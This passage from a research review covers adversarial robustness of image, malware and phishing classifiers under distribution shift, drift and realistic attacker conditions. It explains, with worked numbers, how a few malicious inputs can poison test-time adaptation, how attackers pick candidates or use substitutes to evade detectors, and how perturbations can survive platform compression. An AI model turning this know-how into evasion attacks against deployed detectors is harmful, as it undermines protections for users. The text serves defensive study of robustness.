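Li and colleagues extended the lines to a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images and predicted that it would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These predicted maximums depend heavily on the trend staying straight. A straight line through the two ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models in the table gives 65% at perfect robust accuracy, close to the published figure. Converting the accuracies to positions on a bell curve before fitting the line gives about 75% for a model with 95% robust accuracy on the original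 images, and 88% for one with 99%. No model is near that range, so there is no data to show which extrapolation is better.

Noise, fog, contrast and artistic renditions fit the trend less well, and the models that depart from it are mostly strong ones. One published network lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other networks trained by the same method did not have such a large drop, but networks trained with AutoAugment and IDBH, two schemes for altering training images, did. This suggests that some transformation the two schemes share is responsible.

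On shifted images, none of the methods compared beat the trend by more than 2.6 points. Some training methods did much better than the trend against unfamiliar kinds of attack. One beat it by 16 points, but that method was 0.7 points below the trend on shifted images. Methods designed only for accuracy under shift gave almost no protection against attacks. CARD-Deck, for example, had 83.5% standard accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images but 0.5% robust accuracy.

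Developers often have no labels for deployment traffic, but they may still be able to estimate robust accuracy on it. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust models gave the same answer on attacked images, which requires no labels. For the two shifts they tested, agreement on the original images predicted agreement on the shifted ones almost perfectly.

### Unseen domains and an unseen hospital

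Averages over many shifts can hide cases in which margins shrink much more than standard accuracy suggests. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several sources of images and tested them on a source left out of training. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, gave equal weight to unaltered and attacked images, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255:

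| Images | Standard accuracy, seen → unseen | Robust accuracy, seen → unseen | Boundary error, seen → unseen | Attack success rate, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 16.8 → 18.6 points | 18% → 25% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 19.7 → 18.2 points | 27% → 35% |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 20.9 → 22.0 points | 26% → 32% |
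| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 18.8 → 23.6 points | 26% → 86% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue from hospitals) | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 12.0 → 30.4 points | 13% → 33% |

Robustness carried over fairly well to the first three kinds of image. The hospital result is the most worrying, because a routine check of standard accuracy would have shown a loss of only 4 points, while boundary error rose by 18. Sliding the bell curve predicts a robust accuracy of about 74% at the new hospital, which is 13 points too high, and 14% on the wildlife pictures, where the measured figure was 4%. In both cases the classifier's margins shrank more than a general movement towards the boundary would explain, as one would expect if the new images lay in regions that the training data had not covered.

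Networks trained to be more robust on the seen sources were also more robust on the unseen ones. With TRADES, for example, robust accuracy on unseen VLCS images was 52.8%. Ordinary networks had almost no robust accuracy anywhere, although they usually had the highest standard accuracy on unseen images.

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested certificates from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input. If the most common class has probability p_A and the next has p_B under noise of standard deviation σ, no Euclidean change smaller than

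$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. On PACS, the average R fell by only about 6% on unseen sources. The proof holds for each individual input whatever its source, but a shift can make the noisy copies disagree more, which shrinks R. The loss of certified robustness was about four times as large at the new hospital.

Visual similarity predicted these losses poorly. Photographs were the PACS source least like the other three by Fréchet inception distance (FID), yet certified robustness to sideways shifts of the image was slightly better on photographs than on the training sources. This is probably because the network had been trained on over a million ImageNet photographs before the last stage of training, which used none.

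### Spurious correlations

A spurious feature predicts the class in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If most training pictures of water birds show water, a classifier can use the background instead of the bird. Each wildlife camera photographs the same scene repeatedly, which makes such shortcuts easy to learn and may have contributed to the collapse on TerraIncognita.

Adversarial training can increase or decrease a classifier's reliance on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi showed in 2022 that it increases this reliance under Euclidean attacks, and under ℓ∞ attacks when the spurious feature has the larger scale. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked for exceptions. They trained a linear classifier on Gaussian data with one core and one spurious feature, perturbed the data to attack that classifier,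 and trained a second classifier on the result. They then tested both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature carried no information about the class.

With ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier was often more accurate than the first when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, it was more accurate only if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one. Euclidean perturbations gave no consistent gain.

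A small example shows why the relative strength of the features matters. Let both features have a standard deviation of 1, and let the spurious one point to the right class in 90% of training inputs. One feature has a mean of 2 and the other a mean of 1, and the attacker can change each by 0.5. The linear classifiers with the lowest standard error ("ordinary") and the lowest robust error ("adversarial") on the training mix then perform as follows:

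| Stronger feature | Training | Standard error where the spurious feature misleads | Robust error, feature right 90% of the time | Robust error, feature right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Ordinary | 4.7% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Core | Adversarial | 3.3% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| Spurious | Ordinary | 52% | 19.0% | 44.7% |
| Spurious | Adversarial | 94% | 15.0% | 52.1% |

A change of 0.5 removes half the weaker feature's signal but only a quarter of the stronger feature's, so adversarial training moves weight to the stronger feature. If the stronger feature is the spurious one, the adversarially trained classifier is more robust than the ordinary classifier on the training mix but less robust after the shift. A Euclidean attacker lowers the score by the budget times the length of w, however the weight is divided between the features. In both versions of the example, the best classifier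 at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 relies more on the spurious feature than the ordinary classifier does.

Wang and colleagues tested only synthetic data, partly because it is hard to measure how well a single feature separates the classes in photographs. Results on real data are mixed. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on unseen images in all of Alhamoud's experiments. The drop at the new hospital was only 2 points, which the researchers suggest is because differences between hospitals resemble small pixel changes. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped when a classifier was trained on recordings aimed at individual birds and used on passive recordings of soundscapes. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) addresses spurious features with a method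 that tries to learn only the causes of the label before certifying the classifier.

### More data and more varied data

Extra training data helps under shift, but mainly because it makes the classifier more robust in general. Li and colleagues compared three versions of one large CIFAR-10 network:

| Extra training images | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, shifted images | Boundary error, shifted images |
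|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 35.9% | 31.1 points |
| Generated | 66.2% | 42.8% | 27.9 points |
| Real | 66.0% | 42.6% | 30.7 points |

Each set of extra images added about 7 points of robust accuracy under shift. The linear trend predicts all but about 0.4 points of that gain from the improvement on the original images. Robust accuracy was nearly the same with either set, but the real images raised standard accuracy more than the generated ones, so they left a larger boundary error.

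These extra images resembled CIFAR-10, so the comparison does not test the effect of data collected to cover new conditions. Variety clearly helps standard accuracy. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites work that traced CLIP's resistance to natural shifts mainly to the diversity of its training data. But undefended CLIP models have almost no robust accuracy even on familiar images, so varied data would have to be combined with robust training. Randomly altering the training images is an easy way to add variety, but the results are uneven. TrivialAugment, a simple method of this kind, raised robust accuracy on shifted images by 0.7 points in one network and 1.4 in another.

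### Training on a proxy distribution

When real data are scarce, a developer can train on a proxy distribution, such as the output of an image generator. The classifier then faces a shift from the proxy to the real inputs. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on the damage. Let Rob(h, D) be the average margin of classifier h on distribution D, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. If the real distribution D and the proxy D̃ have the same class proportions, then

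$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side, the conditional Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other without changing class. The proof pairs each real input with a proxy input of the same class. If the two inputs are a distance t apart, the error nearest to one is at most t further from the other, so their margins differ by at most t.

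The theorem covers any change in the inputs, including a shift in deployment traffic, but it concerns an average margin. The distance between the distributions also limits prevalence. If that distance is c, at most a share c/ε of the pairs are more than ε apart, so robust error on the real data at budget ε is at most robust error on the proxy at budget 2ε, plus c/ε. With ε = 0.5 and c = 0.05, c/ε adds 10 percentage points. Once c reaches ε, the limit is at least 100% and therefore useless.

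Because this distance is hard to calculate from samples, Sehwag and colleagues devised a substitute called ARC. They train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both, and record how quickly its accuracy falls towards 50% as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. ARC is the area between this curve and the 50% line, so a small area means that small changes make the two kinds of image indistinguishable. The test is useless without an attacker, because even a four-layer network could tell every generator's unaltered images from real ones almost perfectly.

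They then adversarially trained a network on a million images from each of seven generators and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. Four of the seven show the pattern:

| Training images | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real images | – | – | 48.7% |
| Diffusion model | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
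| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, and FID did not. FID worked in the scaling law for generated data, but only for comparing diffusion models with one another. A poorly chosen generator can also slightly reduce robust accuracy when the training data includes real images. Adding diffusion images to the real ones raised a larger network's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6%, while adding StyleGAN images lowered it to 52.5%.

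A developer might use ARC in the same way to compare training data with a sample of unlabelled deployment traffic. Sehwag and colleagues did not test this use. ARC also ignores labels, so it would miss a change in which inputs belong to which class.

### Adapting in use

Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled inputs a classifier receives during use to update it. One common method adjusts normalization layers, which subtract an average from each internal feature and divide by its spread. It recalculates the average and spread from the current batch of inputs, which partly cancels out changes that affect all inputs alike, such as dimmer lighting. Another method adjusts the classifier's parameters to make its answers more confident. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports that such methods require little computation and are effective on corrupted images.

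Adaptation also lets one user's inputs affect the answers other users get. Suppose a batch contains 95 inputs from each of two classes, and one feature averages 2 in the positive class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Normalization subtracts the batch average, and the classifier then predicts the class from the feature's sign. If an attacker adds 10 inputs with a value of 20 for this feature, the batch average rises from 0 to 1. The positive class's average is then 1 from the boundary instead of 2, and its error rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, even though the attacker changed none of its inputs. With values of 40, the error would be 50%. This weakness cannot be detected by measuring boundary error on a fixed classifier.

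Using the median instead of the average limits the damage. In this example, the median moves by about 0.44 however extreme the 10 inputs are, and the error rises to about 6%. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes MedBN, a published defence that uses the median, and methods that screen out suspicious inputs before the classifier learns from them. Its own defence is a module that developers can wrap around existing adaptation methods.

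Attacks on test-time adaptation need few inputs. *FedPoisonTTP* summarizes experiments in which a few malicious inputs substantially lowered accuracy on standard corrupted-image tests, and one attack, developed on a substitute model, worked against several adaptation methods. Earlier attacks mostly aimed to lower overall accuracy. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that steers the updates so that the classifier fails on chosen inputs. The attack balances that aim against staying unnoticed, so a developer who monitors only overall accuracy could miss it.

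## Classifiers in service: drift, rare targets and what attackers know

Boundary error measures how many inputs an attacker could flip, but an attacker often needs only one. A spammer who finds one message that gets through can send it to everyone. The risk to a deployed classifier therefore also depends on how many inputs an attacker can try, how well they choose them, and how much they know about the classifier.

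### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker has many candidate inputs, such as different malicious programs that would all serve the same purpose, and could flip a share p of them. If the attacker tries k of them and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Share the attacker could flip | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Chance within 20 tries |
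|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 18% |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 64% |
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 99% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an attack success rate of 21%, which is close to the last row of the table. When the share of vulnerable inputs, p, is small, an attacker needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of finding one, so halving p only doubles the number of tries.

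The formula assumes the attacker finds a harmful change whenever one exists. If the attacker finds it only half the time, p is half as large. Near-copies of one program tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 of them may count as only a few independent tries.

Attackers who choose their inputs can succeed in fewer tries than the formula gives. They can pick inputs from a rare class, or use their own classifier to rank candidates and start with those nearest its decision boundary. If a tenth of the candidates contains half of the vulnerable ones, an attacker who can identify that tenth raises p from 1% to 5% and needs 59 tries instead of 299.

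Attackers can also learn from each answer. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines how real attackers behave. One of its cases is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team first, so using fewer queries may have taken more human time.

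Prevalence matters more when queries are limited. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% only delays an attacker who has unlimited tries, but with a limit of 20 it lowers the chance of success from 18% to 2%. The limit has to apply per attacker rather than per account, because an attacker with 15 accounts would get 300 tries. It also doesn't prevent testing elsewhere, and *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

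Combining several filters has a similar effect to lowering p. In slides for a talk on their paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe Facebook's spam defence as a series of layers that an attacker has to pass. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and the system doesn't respond instantly, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from it. If an input had a 10% chance of passing each of three independent layers, it would have a 0.1% chance of passing all three, and the attacker would need about 3,000 tries instead of 29. Real layers probably share some weaknesses, so the gain would be smaller.

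### Rare targets and false alarms

In many security tasks the harmful class is rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than detections. Operators respond by setting the detector to raise fewer alarms. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra et al., 2023) reports that operators of phishing detectors tune them to minimize false alarms, and that many phishing pages get through as a result.

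The same tuning brings the boundary closer to the harmful inputs that the detector still catches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are malicious, and the detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for malicious inputs and −2 for harmless ones. An attacker can lower a score by 0.5:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Malicious inputs caught | Boundary error, malicious inputs | Attack success rate |
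|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 98 | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 1.09 | 10 | 82 | 16.0% | 19.5% |

With the higher threshold, attacks on detected inputs succeed more than four times as often. In a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless inputs, about 98% of the alarms at a threshold of 0 would be correct, compared with 30% in the realistic mixture. The developer would see no reason to raise the threshold, and so would measure robustness at the wrong boundary and miss the problem.

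### Mixed years and unrealistic ratios

In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured how much the choice of test data can inflate a malware detector's results. They retested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They took 10% as a realistic share of malware among Android apps, because estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

Their main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). In each row below, the training and test sets have the same share of malware:

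| Dates of the apps | Share of malware | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test periods mixed | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Training and test periods mixed | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Mixing the periods in the training and test sets inflates the score because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts some members of nearly every family in the training set, but a deployed detector must also classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained.

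A high share of malware inflates the score because it leaves few harmless apps to flag by mistake. When 90% of the apps are malware, a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95, slightly more than Drebin's 0.94 in the third row. At 10% malware, the same detector would score 0.18.

Collecting malicious and harmless apps from different years causes another error. The detector can then learn to recognize an app's age, for example from the system functions it calls, and score well without learning much about malware. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore recommend that all training apps predate all test apps, that malicious and harmless test apps come from the same period, and that the test set have a realistic share of malware.

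Even a realistic test's results hold only for the period it covers. Over 2015 and 2016, a neural network using Drebin's features did better than Drebin, with an average F1 of 0.64 compared with 0.58. In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested both on 259,230 apps, training on 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2018. Drebin did better, scoring 0.47 compared with the network's 0.36. With the periods mixed, they had scored almost the same, at 0.85 and 0.84.

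Researchers cannot always put their examples in chronological order, because a malware sample's creation date is generally unavailable (*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, 2026).

### Retraining for drift and for attacks

Security researchers call this gradual change in the inputs drift. Drift in malware is partly deliberate, unlike fog or a new hospital's tissue stains. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *REPLICANT* that malware authors continually adapt their programs to avoid detection, so some of the falling F1 scores above probably reflect successful evasion.

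McFadden and colleagues also tested whether updating a detector for drift protects it against attack. They followed seven kinds of Android malware detector over three years. Some versions retrained every month on 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detector was uncertain about them:

| Version of the detector | Average F1 | White-box attack success rate | Black-box attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
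| Ordinary training, never updated | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary training, monthly updates | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, never updated | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, monthly updates with unaltered apps | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, monthly updates with unaltered and attacked apps | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Fresh data almost doubled the ordinary detector's F1 score but barely reduced the attack success rate. Extra photographs had a similar effect on ordinarily trained image classifiers. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks but did little about drift.

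The fourth row is the most important for a developer who maintains a robust detector. Updating such a detector with recent, correctly labelled, unaltered apps raised the success rate of white-box attacks from 0.1% to 19.4%. New data can therefore make adversarial examples more common if the updates leave out attacked inputs. Including attacked inputs in the updates preserved almost all of the robustness without lowering F1.

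Unlike real attackers, those in this experiment did not adapt over the three years. Their near-zero success rates therefore show that the detectors resisted the kind of attack they were trained against, but a new kind might succeed much more often.

Monthly updates also require experts to label samples, which *Trident* describes as costly and slow. Some malware detectors reduce this work by aligning the features of new, mostly unlabelled malware with those of older, labelled malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) warns that robustness learned on the older malware may not carry over to the newer. Another option is a separate drift detector, which warns when inputs no longer resemble the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work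 differently against drift detectors, so testing the classifier alone does not show how well the two work together.

### When the attacker has a different model and different data

An attacker who cannot see a classifier can train a substitute, alter inputs until they fool it, and hope that they also fool the original. Researchers often train the substitute on the original's training data, which a real attacker would seldom have. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) varied the data source, network design and class balance separately for attacker and defender.

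The study covered three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of photographs through Bing and another through Google, and removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures. They trained three network designs on each set at four levels of class balance, from an equal split to a 20/80 split, which gave 24 networks per task and 72 in total. They prepared attacks on every network and tried them on all 24 networks for the same task. They used 13 kinds of alteration, including six simple ones, such as blurring, that need no substitute network. In total, they ran about 13,000 tests.

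Each kind of mismatch had a different effect:

- **Network design.** This mismatch did the most damage to the attacks. Most of them transferred poorly between designs, and the best was one whose inventors had built it to transfer.
- **Class balance.** When the defender's classes were split 20 to 80, attacks on the smaller class worked whatever balance the attacker had trained with. Attacks on the larger class rarely did, and they needed bigger changes.
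- **Data source.** On men and women, attacks prepared with Bing pictures worked better against Google-trained networks than attacks in the other direction. On cats and dogs, the direction made almost no difference.

A decision boundary closer to the rare class would explain the class-balance result. In security work, the rare class is often malware or spam.

The comparison of data sources covers only the two cases in which the attacker's and the target's training data came from different sources, so it does not measure how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker has the wrong data. But attacks transferred comparatively well between networks of the same design, even when the networks were trained on pictures from different search engines. Keeping the training data secret may therefore protect a classifier less than using an unusual design.

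Attacks also transferred better on harder tasks. They mostly failed on bicycles and motorbikes, where the networks' F1 scores were 0.96 to 0.99, and transferred best on men and women, where the scores were 0.82 to 0.95. This is weak evidence that accuracy itself protects a classifier, because there were only three tasks and tasks differ in many other ways. The attacks could also change each colour value by up to 0.3 of its range, about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the results may not hold for smaller changes.

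Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied a similar scheme to five detectors of faked faces. All the detectors and substitutes learned from one collection of videos, and the researchers attacked images from that collection and from an unfamiliar one. They counted every attacked image that a detector got wrong, including any that it would have got wrong without an attack:

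| Images attacked | Substitute | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collection | Same design | 85.7% | 20.2% |
| Familiar collection | Different design | 68.7% | 34.2% |
| Unfamiliar collection | Same design | 53.0% | 58.4% |
| Unfamiliar collection | Different design | 55.8% | 59.9% |

Adversarial training prevented most of the errors that attacks caused on familiar images, but slightly increased them on unfamiliar ones. Performance on unattacked images from the unfamiliar collection improved a little. A developer could therefore test a detector on attacked familiar images and unattacked new ones, get good results on both, and still deploy one that is no more robust in use than before.

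### Processing by sharing platforms

Online platforms resize and compress pictures before anyone else sees them, which might erase a faint adversarial change. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tested detectors of AI-generated images against changes designed to survive this processing. They confined the changes to a band across the top or bottom of the picture, 22% of its height, because people often add captions there.

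On unattacked images, the main detector had an AUC of 0.996. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random AI-generated image a higher "fake" score than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. After the attacked images went through simulated platform processing, the AUC was 0.705, and the share of AI-generated images that passed as real had risen from 5.5% to 78%. A weaker attack, which applied the same change to every image, let 34.5% pass as real.

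Budhkar and colleagues conclude that laboratory tests substantially overstate robustness in deployment. Their measurements do support the claim that near-perfect results on clean images are a poor guide to results on attacked images on a platform. However, they don't report results for attacks alone or for the platform's processing alone, so the loss due to the platform is unknown.

The 78% figure is also doubtful. Half the images in the data set were generated, so if 78% of those had passed as real, accuracy could not have exceeded 61%, yet the paper reports 88.5%. A second analysis, described as using the same detector and band, gives an AUC of 0.938 and a pass rate of 35.6%, close to the results for the single shared change. It is safer to conclude that at least a third of the generated images passed as real. All the generated images came from one generator, and the real photographs came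 from an existing research collection, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart.

### Attacks on working systems

There is less evidence about real attackers than about attacks in laboratories. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages lay so close to the detector's decision boundary that they needed checking by hand.

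The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks known for decades. This evidence covers only one detector in one month, but it suggests that gaps in the training data put far more inputs near the boundary than careful perturbation did. The researchers asked in a slide whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered that they could not prove it yet.

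Later reports have found much the same. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, and adds that outsiders cannot normally query such detectors. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS, and found that some were tests by academics with no malicious purpose.

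An attacker can find adversarial examples by trial and error even without gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests. Alecci and colleagues cite research which found that people used simple image filters to get pornographic pictures past social networks' detectors. Simple methods do not always work, however. In *SpacePhish* (2022), Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan found that realistic evasion attempts requiring few resources reduced the performance of phishing detectors by 3% to 10%, and that the most realistic attempts had no measurable effect on some detectors.

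A phishing page that gets past a detector must also deceive the people who see it. Without mentioning phishing, Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded the security company's stricter threshold. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude, and participants easily recognized some of the ones they saw, but the best deceived nearly everyone, including people with expertise in computing.

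### Why figures from live traffic are scarce

The 9,000 phishing pages are probably the nearest thing to a published count, but they do not give a boundary error because the count lacks both the total number of pages the detector processed and the phishing pages it confidently passed as harmless. A page near the boundary also has not necessarily crossed it because of a deliberate change. Draganovic's group describes the month's 9,000 cases as evasions, while Apruzzese's group describes them in its slides as inputs the detector was uncertain about.

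Outsiders can rarely fill these gaps. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) studied 100 of the company's evasive pages without access to the detector, and noted that only the attacker could say for certain which tactics they had used on a page. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues write in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems. Even an exact figure for one model might therefore differ greatly from the share of attacks that get through the whole system.

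An operator with full access could measure boundary error directly by labelling a random sample of live inputs and attacking each one. The sample must be very large when targets are rare. If one input in 1,000 is malicious, a sample of 100,000 contains about 100 malicious inputs, and a measured boundary error of 10% among them has a margin of error of about 6 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes about a million labelled inputs, and drift may have changed the boundary error before the labelling is finished. Labelling only the inputs that the detector flags as suspicious would take much less work, but it would miss the harmful inputs that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence.
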